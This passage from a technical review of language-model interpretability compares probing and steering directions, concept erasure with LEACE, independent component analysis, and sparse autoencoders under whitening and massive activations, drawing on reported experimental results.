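Each entry of a is the covariance between one measurement and the filter's output. In the example, the entry for the pure noise is zero. Applied to Fisher's discriminant, with π as the share of texts that have the concept, the formula gives

ΣΣ_W⁻¹Δ = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δ)Δ,

a multiple of the mean difference. For the probe (0.1, 1) and two equally large classes, the pattern is (15, 1.5).

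This is a reason to probe with the adjusted direction and steer with the mean difference. But the pattern describes only how the hidden states of two sets of texts differ, not how later layers respond to that difference, so we need experiments to find out whether the mean difference steers well.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure uses the filter and the pattern together. Its goal is to edit hidden states so that no linear classifier can detect a concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that an edit achieves this exactly when it gives every class the same mean. Of all the linear edits that do so, their method picks the one that changes the hidden states least in mean square. It whitens the hidden states, projects out the directions that correlate with the class labels, and undoes the whitening. With two classes, this amounts to

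r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δ)]Δ, where w = Σ⁻¹Δ.

The bracket contains the filter's reading of the concept, and the edit subtracts that amount of the pattern.

The more obvious method is an orthogonal projection, which removes each hidden state's component along Δ. In the example, LEACE does not change a hidden state that deviates from the mean by (10, −1), because its filter reading is zero. An orthogonal projection reduces the deviation to (0.2, −1.98). With equally large classes, the total variance is 126. The orthogonal projection removes nearly all of this variance, with a mean squared change of 124, compared with 76 for LEACE.

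The difference matters when researchers erase a concept to find out how much a model depends on it. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer and measured the loss in bits per byte of text. They compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that ignores correlations between features.

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
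| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

SAL also damages other information, so using it alone would have led researchers to overestimate how much these models rely on parts of speech. In another test, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between its hit rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

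Erasing a concept can harm a related one, even with the smallest possible edit. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) analyzes two concepts whose directions have a cosine of ρ. Erasing one by orthogonal projection leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length, which is 19% when ρ = 0.9. A different linear map can erase the first concept and preserve the second completely, but it has to stretch some other vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 for the same ρ.

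LEACE also equalises only the class means, so a nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) therefore first applies a version of LEACE and then trains a second projection to make the classes' whole distributions match.

### Mass-mean probing

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared probes for whether a simple statement is true, using three sizes of LLaMA-2. They argued that logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, can miss the direction that represents truth. If another feature varies along a direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe to avoid interference from that feature. They proved that, with unlimited data and equal class covariances, logistic regression converges on the covariance-adjusted direction.

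Their alternative, mass-mean probing, keeps the mean difference as the candidate truth direction. They multiplied it by Σ_W⁻¹ only when classifying statements from the data set used to build the probe. For other data sets they used the plain mean difference, which makes sense because the interfering features may vary differently there. In the two larger models, mass-mean probes generalised about as well as logistic regression.

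Marks and Tegmark then steered the models with these directions while the models classified translations of Spanish words as correct or incorrect. In the table, 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means it made the model treat a false statement as it treats a true one, or the reverse.

| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
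|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Locations of cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| The same, with negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
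| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mean difference steered much better in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, the mean difference was better at making false statements look true, but logistic regression was better at making true statements look false. Part of the gap may come from step size. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that the step would change the probe's score for an average false statement to its score for an average true one. The step is therefore the projection of Δ onto the probe's direction, which is never longer than Δ. In the two-dimensional example, Fisher's discriminant would get a step of 1.99 and the mean difference a step of 10.05. A fair comparison has to disturb the model equally with each direction.

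### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Earlier work by Park, Choe and Veitch had related the two roles through an inner product from the unembedding vectors, whereas Sadeghi and Becker kept the ordinary geometry of the hidden states. They tested a whole family of directions,

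w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δ.

A very large λ gives the mean difference, and a smaller λ adjusts it more strongly for the covariance. Here λ is measured in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. When λ = τ, the formula gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and to an isotropic covariance with the same total variance.

λ works like the constant ε that Soft-ZCA adds to every variance before whitening. It lets the formula scale down the dominant directions without magnifying the weakest ones. At λ = τ, the formula scales down directions with about the average variance or more, and at λ = 100τ, only those with variances of around 100τ or more.

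Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness, using answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, using Yelp reviews. They took the last token's hidden state from a layer slightly before the middle of the network. They evaluated probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

To test steering, they added w_λ to the hidden state and measured the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one, or for positive over negative words at the end of a review. They measured the side effect as the average KL divergence between next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 unrelated sentences. They compared all directions at the same small side effect, so a direction couldn't score higher just by disturbing the model more.

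Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new texts. The mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the mean difference. The last two columns of the table give steering effects relative to the mean difference. The first number in each pair comes from the main experiment, and the second from a repeat with matched texts. The "best direction" is the one that steered best on half of the test data, and its score comes from the other half.

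| Concept | Model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect of best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 → 0.29 | 1.01 → 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 → 0.19 | 1.10 → 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 → 1.30 | 1.07 → 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 → 0.22 | 1.31 → 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 → 0.34 | 1.56 → 1.31 |
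| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 → 0.54 | 1.27 → 0.99 |

For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered weakly, and no direction clearly beat the mean difference in the main experiment. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better than the mean difference.

The sentiment result depended on the texts used to compute the directions. In the main experiment, the probe's input was up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained the review's first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The one large gain with matched texts, for truthfulness in Gemma, came from a weaker baseline, because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's own effect by two-thirds.

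The gap between the best probe and the best steering direction was more stable, and remained in all six combinations with matched texts. Sadeghi and Becker also tested ten depths in each model. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. Changing the permitted side effect by a factor of 16 didn't move the best steering direction below 3τ. When they rotated the hidden state towards a direction instead of adding the direction to it, the gap appeared in all four cases where the rotation reached the required side effect.

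Most of the pattern can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the model's behaviour. The directions at λ = τ had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and holding the side effect fixed allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so the assumption predicts a weak effect for them. Across the family, the predicted effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones. The predictions were too low for intermediate directions for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so some of the steering effect there comes from components at right angles to the mean difference.

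Gemma's mean difference steered the model but was barely better than chance as a probe, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component that helps with neither probing nor steering. A single coordinate likewise dominated the negation directions that Nguyen and colleagues computed in the same model. If a coordinate like that also varies widely within each class, it would outweigh the other coordinates' contributions to the probe's score.

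The separation may not hold for every concept. Sadeghi and Becker also computed directions for whether a model could answer a factual question, and steered the models towards "I don't know". In Qwen and Gemma, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. Steering with the mean difference raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the model was unsure of, but by only 2 to 5 points on those it repeated consistently.

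### Carrying directions between models

Probes and displacements transform differently when moved between models, just as they do under whitening. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between different models' hidden states on neutral text. A map M from model A to model B takes a displacement δ to Mδ. Moving a probe from A to B instead requires the transpose of the map from B to A.

The choice of rule had a large effect in Gemma. Under the correct rule, probes from the other models kept 86 to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, but they kept at most 17% under the rule for displacements.

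With the correct rule for each, probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance, and mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the target's steering effect. Probes transferred better in 11 of 12 cases, which suggests that directions for reading a concept correspond more closely across these models than directions for changing it. But AUROC can't rise much above 0.98, which makes losses in a good probe look small. On a scale without this ceiling, probes transferred better in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss in steering.

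### Confounded mean differences

The mean difference includes everything that differs between the two sets of texts. If most of the examples of a concept are about cooking, adding the mean difference will also push the model towards cooking. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses covariance to remove such confounds.

They start with the average hidden state for each of many concepts and measure how far the target's average lies from the mean of all the averages. For each concept c, they also compute a scatter matrix S_c, the second moment of its hidden states about that common centre. They then form

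A = S_target − r × (average S_c of the other concepts),

keep the k leading eigenvectors of A, and project the target's displacement onto them. This favours directions in which the target's hidden states spread out more than those of the other concepts. Unlike whitening, it either keeps a direction or deletes it and doesn't rescale what remains.

To test the method, Xenos and colleagues introduced a confound. They grouped the instructions for ten concepts by topic and built a skewed data set in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. Without projection, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its score on AxBench, a steering benchmark with a 0-to-2 scale, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With projection, the cosine was 0.07 and the score was 0.543, 12% lower than with balanced data. Deleting the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583.

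The full method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, it scored 75 to 151% higher than the ordinary mean difference. Xenos and colleagues tuned k and r for each concept, but the method still came first in 10 of the 12 combinations with fixed values. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better on AxBench, scoring 0.97 on Llama against the method's 0.78.

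These results and Sadeghi and Becker's both suggest a partial correction. The best steering directions in the λ family mostly had λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the formula discounts only the directions with the most within-class variance. Xenos and colleagues also remove directions in which hidden states vary for reasons unrelated to the target. Both methods could overcorrect. For example, if the target is a formal style and the other concepts' texts also vary in formality, Xenos and colleagues' projection may delete part of the target concept.

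### Unreliable steering vectors

Steering works poorly for some concepts, even with carefully paired examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours. Each vector came from 250 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair had the same question, but only one had an answer that showed the behaviour. Steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

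Two properties of the training data predicted which behaviours Braun could steer. One was directional agreement, the average cosine between the difference within each pair and the overall mean difference. The other was the separation of the two classes along the mean difference, d(Δ) in the notation above. An earlier paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports the same two predictors. Braun also tried seven ways of prompting for each behaviour, with and without instructions and examples. The resulting vectors were quite different, but steering still moved 29 to 43% of the test questions the wrong way.

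Braun suggests that no single direction represents the unreliable behaviours well. Sadeghi and Becker's results make it harder to use separation as a test, because Gemma's mean difference hardly separated the classes but still steered the model. A low d(Δ) can mean that the model represents the concept in a complicated way, or just that the mean difference has a large, noisy component that doesn't affect the behaviour.

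Fisher's discriminant discounts noisy components, so it might help tell these cases apart. Braun found that it separated the classes completely even for behaviours that were hard to steer, but this is weak evidence about how the model represents those behaviours, because Braun fitted and tested the discriminant on the same 1,000 hidden states, which have 4,096 dimensions. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear direction can separate almost any labelling perfectly, including a random one.

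### Estimating the covariance from few texts

Estimating a covariance matrix takes far more data than estimating a mean difference. In 4,096 dimensions, a mean difference has 4,096 entries, while a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct ones. In Braun's experiments, 150 pairs were enough for most mean differences to reach a cosine of 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs, though this is slightly optimistic because the 150 pairs were among the 500.

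Sadeghi and Becker also had fewer texts than dimensions, so their Σ_W had no inverse. As λ shrinks towards zero, w_λ then approaches the part of Δ at right angles to every training text's deviation from its class mean, rather than Fisher's discriminant. All the training texts of a class have exactly the same score along that direction, so the separation on the training data is infinite, but it reflects which texts happened to be in the sample.

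The term λI prevents this by pulling the estimated covariance towards an isotropic one. The best λ for probing therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the model. With more texts, the estimate of Σ_W would improve, and the best λ would probably be smaller, which would move the probe further from the mean difference. The value λ = τ won't necessarily suit other probes.

Unlabelled text can help because the covariance of all the texts gives the same discriminant as the within-class covariance, so only the two class means need labels. But the unlabelled texts have to resemble the labelled ones, or their covariance will describe the wrong kind of noise. Software can label parts of speech automatically, so Belrose and colleagues could use about 4.2 million tokens in their erasure experiments, roughly 1,000 for each dimension of LLaMA-7B. Xenos and colleagues warn that their scatter matrices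 become unreliable with very few examples per concept.

### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe that succeeds along a low-variance direction shows that the hidden states contain the information. The language probes that worked without the two dominant components are an example. But the probe may give a direction weight because it helps cancel noise, and later layers may never read the concept from that direction.

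Sadeghi and Becker's data allow a rough test of whether the model's behaviour depends on the hidden state only through the probe's score. If it did, a small step along the probe's direction would have more effect than an equally long step along the mean difference. The ratio of the two effects would be 1 divided by the cosine between the two directions, or between 2.2 and 4 near the best probes. The measured ratios in the main experiment were between 0.21 and 1.00, even though the steps along the probe directions were somewhat longer. In these models and layers, the behaviour evidently depends on more than the probe's score.

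Low-variance directions can still matter, since later layers can amplify them. Each gate in a feed-forward layer is itself a filter that training could have tuned to cancel noise.

Interventions and probes often give different results about where a concept matters. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, predictions worsened most at layer 11, whereas linear probes identified parts of speech most accurately from earlier layers.

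Interventions can also mislead. Erasing one concept may damage another that lies close to it, as the calculation in *Hidden not Deleted* shows. A vector can also steer a concept without representing it. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text made the 13-billion-parameter model accept false translations almost as effectively as the mean difference between true and false statements about cities. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 on those translations, so a data set where true statements are often unlikely, such as Marks and Tegmark's negated statements, would better test which concept the vector changes.

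## Finding features with sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis

Probing and steering start from a concept already named. Researchers also search hidden states for meaningful directions without using labels, hoping to find concepts nobody thought to look for. Covariance alone can't identify these directions, and the dominant directions can distort methods that use more than covariance.

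### Why whitening leaves the axes open

A covariance matrix records only second-order structure, the averages of products of two coordinates. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so we can't use variance to choose one set of axes over another.

Two clouds of points in the plane can have different shapes even if both have mean zero and identity covariance. Suppose one is Gaussian, so it looks the same from every angle. The other has two independent coordinates, each equal to 0 with probability 90%, √10 with probability 5%, and −√10 with probability 5%. Its variance is 0.1 × 10 = 1 in every direction, but the axes are obvious in a plot because 81% of its points lie at the origin, 18% lie elsewhere on the two axes, and only 1% lie off the axes, at four corners.

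The fourth moment reveals them too. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess kurtosis is E[y⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and positive for a variable that is usually small but occasionally very large. Each coordinate of the second cloud has an excess kurtosis of 0.1 × 100 − 3 = 7. Along a direction at angle θ to the first axis, it is

7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ),

which falls to 3.5 halfway between the axes.

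Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference. It whitens the data, then rotates it to make the coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible. This works because a mixture of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. ICA recovers the axes only up to order and sign, and it can't recover any from Gaussian data.

### Independent components in language models

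Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to word embeddings in 2023. In one set of 300-dimensional embeddings, words such as "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" had high values on one axis, while "cars" and "ferrari" had high values on another. "Ferrari" also had a high value on an axis where "italian" ranked highest, so two coordinates captured much of its meaning.

They then ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages, including English, Arabic and Japanese. They used translations only afterwards, to match the axes. Many axes corresponded across languages, such as those for first names, plants, and ships and the sea. When they matched principal components the same way, the correspondence was much less clear, probably because PCA identifies axes by their variance. When two axes have similar variances, small differences between corpora can rotate them into each other. ICA axes also matched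 between static word embeddings and BERT's hidden states, and between different image models.

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) extended the method to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million hidden states per layer. The standard algorithm converged on raw hidden states in only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. It succeeded in 10 after they scaled each hidden state to length 1 and accepted a fit once 95% of the components had settled. The scaling limits the influence of tokens with massive activations.

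The printed objective maximises the average of log cosh y over the coordinates. This would wrongly favour Gaussian directions over sparse ones, because the average is about 0.37 for a Gaussian and 0.25 for a coordinate of the sparse cloud. In practice the algorithm finds minima as well as maxima, so the misprint need not affect the results.

The ICA directions were much less Gaussian than random directions, which mainly confirms that the algorithm worked. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction mixes so many sources that it looks Gaussian. With 768 sources like those in the example, a random direction would have an average excess kurtosis of about 0.03.

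A single token can give a direction high kurtosis. A whitened vector in d dimensions has a length of about √d, so in a sample of n Gaussian vectors, the direction through any one of them has an excess kurtosis of about d²/n. With a million vectors, that is 0.6 for GPT-2 and 5.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Liu and Han's worked examples from GPT-2 have values from 23 to 298, far too high for a single token to explain.

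Human labels are more informative. Annotators examined 50 randomly chosen components from each of three models and labeled 127 of the 150 with high confidence. A second annotator tested those 127 labels by writing new sentences that should or should not activate each component, and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. One GPT-2 component responded to the word "after", and another to advice about video games but not to similar sentences about dinner or office work. The audit covered only ICA components, so it doesn't show whether other directions are as easy to label.

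Comparing ICA with PCA tests the choice of rotation more directly. Liu and Han trained probes on only a few coordinates at a time, a test called sparse probing. ICA coordinates consistently did better than principal components, although both are linear functions of the same hidden states. A coordinate's variance is evidently a poor guide to whether that coordinate alone represents a concept.

But ICA returns at most as many components as the space has dimensions, and a model may represent many more concepts than that.

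### Sparse autoencoders and the dominant direction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn more features than there are dimensions. It converts a hidden state h into a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = σ(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. In a ReLU autoencoder, σ sets negative values to zero, and training minimises

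‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖f‖₁,

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the activations and β sets how strongly the penalty favours sparsity. A Top-K autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

The average squared error is a sum over principal components, Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ, where λᵢ is the variance along component i and uᵢ is the fraction of it that the autoencoder fails to explain. If the first component holds a share w₁ of the variance, the total unexplained fraction is

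w₁u₁ + (1 − w₁)u_rest.

When w₁ is close to 1, an autoencoder can score very well by reconstructing just one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured this in the middle layers of ten models, where w₁ ranged from 70% to 99.9%. In Qwen2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

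A few tokens can produce this dominance. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced w₁ from 97% to 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B, w₁ stayed at 99.7% after the same change, so the first token can't be the only source there. When Delisle and Tan evaluated Qwen Scope, a set of published autoencoders for Qwen models, they found that excluding the 0.8% of tokens with the largest hidden-state norms reduced w₁ from 99.7% to 2.9% in one layer.

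The dominant direction also affects which features look important. Delisle and Tan removed one feature at a time from the reconstruction and ranked the features by how much the model's predictions worsened. They trained each autoencoder again from a different random start and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with a feature in the new dictionary was at least 0.7. In the five worst-affected models, only 5 to 11% of the 50 top-ranked features were shared, compared with 47 to 63% of all features.

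A two-feature example explains how this happens. Let v be the dominant direction and u any direction at right angles to it. An autoencoder can represent a·v with one feature along v, or with two features,

cos θ v + sin θ u and cos θ v − sin θ u,

whose sideways parts cancel. Since u can be almost anything, different runs can settle on different pairs. If cos²θ = 0.1, removing both features leaves a squared error of a², but removing just one leaves 2.5a², nine-tenths of it sideways. So each feature looks more important than the signal they jointly represent. This matches an experiment on four of the models, where deleting only the sideways part of each top feature caused 88 to 100% of the damage from deleting the whole feature.

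The pair needs total activations of a/cos θ, or 3.2a, whereas a single aligned feature needs only a. Top-K limits the number of active features but not the size of their activations, so it does not favor the single feature. Adding a penalty on activation size to the Top-K autoencoders for GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6% to 95% and changed sparsity and error by less than 1%. But the number of partly aligned features grew from 65 to about 1,300 per dictionary, and these still made up 73% of the top 50. The penalty made such features reproducible instead of replacing them with one aligned feature, so the two-feature argument explains only part of the result.

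Delisle and Tan's main remedy, called bypass, subtracts the first component before training and adds it back to the output. In the models where important features had been less reproducible than average, this raised sharing among the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the first component in every model tested, by 0.8 to 33.9%. Excluding extreme tokens from training is riskier. A GPT-2 autoencoder trained this way and then used on all tokens had an error outside the first component 77 times the variance there.

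### Training on whitened vectors

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) whitened the hidden states of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before training sparse autoencoders on them. The paper reports 40 configurations, each trained with and without whitening, but the settings it lists give 20 such pairs, or 40 autoencoders in all. The table shows average scores, with the score without whitening listed first. Spurious-correlation removal tests whether deleting features can remove a bias from a classifier. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting a class's features affects the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes.

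| Measure | ReLU | Top-K |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one feature | 0.757 → 0.812 | 0.754 → 0.809 |
| Spurious-correlation removal | 0.176 → 0.271 | 0.311 → 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 → 0.098 | 0.141 → 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 → 0.772 | 0.837 → 0.794 |

For Top-K, the changes in spurious-correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation were not statistically significant. Both measures are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested them on synthetic data with known features. At the standard setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how well an autoencoder recovered the true features. On spurious-correlation removal, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. On real hidden states, both scores could fall as training continued. Chanin recommends using neither measure.

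The gain in sparse probing is more convincing. Whitening raised the average score by about 0.055 for both types of autoencoder, and Chanin estimates that a difference above 0.035 between a single pair of scores is unlikely to be noise. But a better score doesn't necessarily mean better features. Chanin cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features did as well as trained autoencoders on this kind of test.

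Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening gives all directions equal importance, and that explained variance falls because the autoencoder spends part of its capacity on noise. This doesn't fit their method as they describe it. They undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction error. In whitened coordinates, that error is

Σᵢ λᵢ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²,

so an error along a dominant direction costs exactly as much as it did without whitening.

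Whitening also does not change what the autoencoder can express, because its encoder can absorb the whitening matrix W, as a linear classifier can, and its decoder can absorb W⁻¹. But whitening can change the starting point and course of training, and the effect of constraints on the weights or activations.

For ReLU autoencoders, whitening makes the penalty relatively lighter on the dominant directions. Suppose the decoder columns have length 1, as is common, and a feature points along principal direction i. The penalty shrinks the feature's contribution by β/2 on raw vectors and by β/(2√λᵢ) on whitened vectors, measured in the original units. With variances of 100 and 1 and β = 2, the shrinkage is 1 in both directions before whitening, but 0.1 and 1 afterwards.

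Whitening also changes the scale of the activations, so the same β can produce a different number of active features. Sarawatula and Klindt don't report that number for the ReLU autoencoders. Top-K autoencoders keep it nearly fixed, and whitening no longer improves their results on the two intervention tests. This suggests that a difference in sparsity may explain the gains in the ReLU autoencoders.

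They also argue that whitening makes training easier. Their evidence is a simulation with two sources in two dimensions, in which the sparsest solution after whitening is also the most accurate. That is essentially the argument for ICA, and it involves neither a reconstruction loss nor more features than dimensions. The Top-K results count against this explanation, because the whitened autoencoders explained less variance in the original space, where training minimises reconstruction error.

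Whitening moves the imbalance from the encoder to the decoder. The encoder's inputs now have equal variance, which helps gradient descent train its parameters. But the loss now weights the decoder's errors by λᵢ, so gradient descent updates the decoder's parameters for dominant directions much faster than the others. Adam would offset much of this difference.

The initial weights offer another possible explanation for the gain in probing. Training often starts with the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder, as in Delisle and Tan's experiments. In whitened coordinates, a feature with decoder column d adds the pattern p = W⁻¹d to the hidden state, and reads its activation with the filter

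Wᵀd = WᵀWp = Σ⁻¹p.

Whitening starts each feature with the covariance-adjusted filter for its pattern p, rather than with p itself. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, partly adjusted directions were much better probes than mean differences. This starting point could explain why one-feature probes improved with whitening for both types of autoencoder, though Sarawatula and Klindt don't say how they set the initial weights. Starting an ordinary autoencoder from the equivalent weights would test this explanation.

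Delisle and Tan directly compared whitening with bypass, using Top-K autoencoders with the same total number of coefficients. They appear to have measured training error in whitened coordinates, where equal weighting is a more plausible explanation.

| Model | Unexplained outside first component: standard | Bypass | Whitened | Prediction loss: standard | Bypass | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
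| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 4.114 | 4.116 | 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 3.196 | 3.184 | 3.202 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 20.2% | 19.6% | 2.505 | 2.465 | 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 3.042 | 3.036 | 3.041 |

The prediction loss is the language model's own loss when the reconstruction replaces its hidden states. Whitening clearly helped only in Qwen2.5-7B, where it did about as well as bypass, and most of that gain probably came from shrinking the direction with the largest variance. Before whitening, Delisle and Tan added a constant equal to 1/10,000 of the largest variance to every variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, this constant is about 300 times the average variance of the other directions, so whitening left their relative sizes mostly unchanged. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, the constant is much closer to that average, so whitening equalised the other directions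 more, but without clear benefit.

Bypass changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average in sparse probing with 20 features. The improvement that Sarawatula and Klindt found with one feature may therefore have little to do with the dominant direction, although the two tests differ.

### Features that are active much of the time

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to learn features that are rarely active, but some features are active on a large share of tokens. These dense features could be faults of training or represent signals that the model carries most of the time. The question matters for whitening because one might expect the dominant directions to produce dense features.

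Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features in Gemma 2 2B, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by these features from the hidden states of layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the new autoencoder learned dense features as before. So dense features reflect something in the hidden states, although this experiment doesn't show that the model uses it.

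Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Activations can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent both sides of a line. One such pair captured most of the first principal component, with a cosine above 0.75, and it persisted when the researchers varied the autoencoder's size and sparsity. They couldn't readily say what it meant. The other dense features lay mostly outside the space spanned by the top five components. Being active often and having a large variance are therefore mostly different properties, at least in this model.

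Some dense features have a recognisable role. In early layers, several track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is always relevant to predicting the next token. In layer 25, about a fifth of the dense features raise or lower the scores of many tokens that begin with the same letter. The researchers estimate they have explained fewer than half of all dense features, and suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

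The clearest causal evidence comes from features along directions in which the unembedding vectors have almost no component. Removing one pair of these features made the model's predictions more confident, even though the pair has little direct effect on the token scores. The effect shrank considerably when Sun, Stolfo and colleagues held RMSNorm's divisor fixed. The pair's direction seems to control the model's confidence. A larger component along this direction lengthens the hidden state, so RMSNorm divides it by a larger number and the differences between token scores shrink.

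Gemma 2 2B may be a favourable model for finding a stable pair of features along the first component. In their own dictionary for this model, Delisle and Tan found two features closely aligned with that component, and both reappeared in every run. Four of their other dictionaries had one such feature. The remaining five had none and represented the component only through partly aligned features that changed from run to run.

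## Whitening the output vocabulary and other choices of inner product

Cosines, lengths and right angles depend on the inner product. The ordinary inner product of x and y is x·y, but any symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues defines another, xᵀMy. Whitening hidden states amounts to choosing M = Σ⁻¹, the inverse of their covariance. Researchers have also derived M from a model's unembedding vectors or from the predictions the model makes with them.

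### Why the softmax leaves the inner product open

The score of token t is h·eₜ, where eₜ is the token's unembedding vector and h is the last hidden state after the final normalisation. Take any invertible matrix A and any vector c, and replace

eₜ with A(eₜ − c), and h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh.

The new score is h·eₜ − h·c. Subtracting the same h·c from every score changes no probability.

Suppose the vectors from the earlier whitening example, (10, 1) and (10, −1), are the unembedding vectors of two tokens, and h = (0.1, 2). The tokens' scores are 3 and −1. Whitening divides the first coordinate of each token vector by 10, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1). If we multiply the first coordinate of h by 10 to compensate, h becomes (1, 2) and the scores are still 3 and −1, but the cosine between the two tokens falls from 0.98 to 0. Cain's argument that cosines depend on arbitrary coordinates therefore holds exactly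 at the output, although normalisation mostly rules it out for hidden states inside a transformer.

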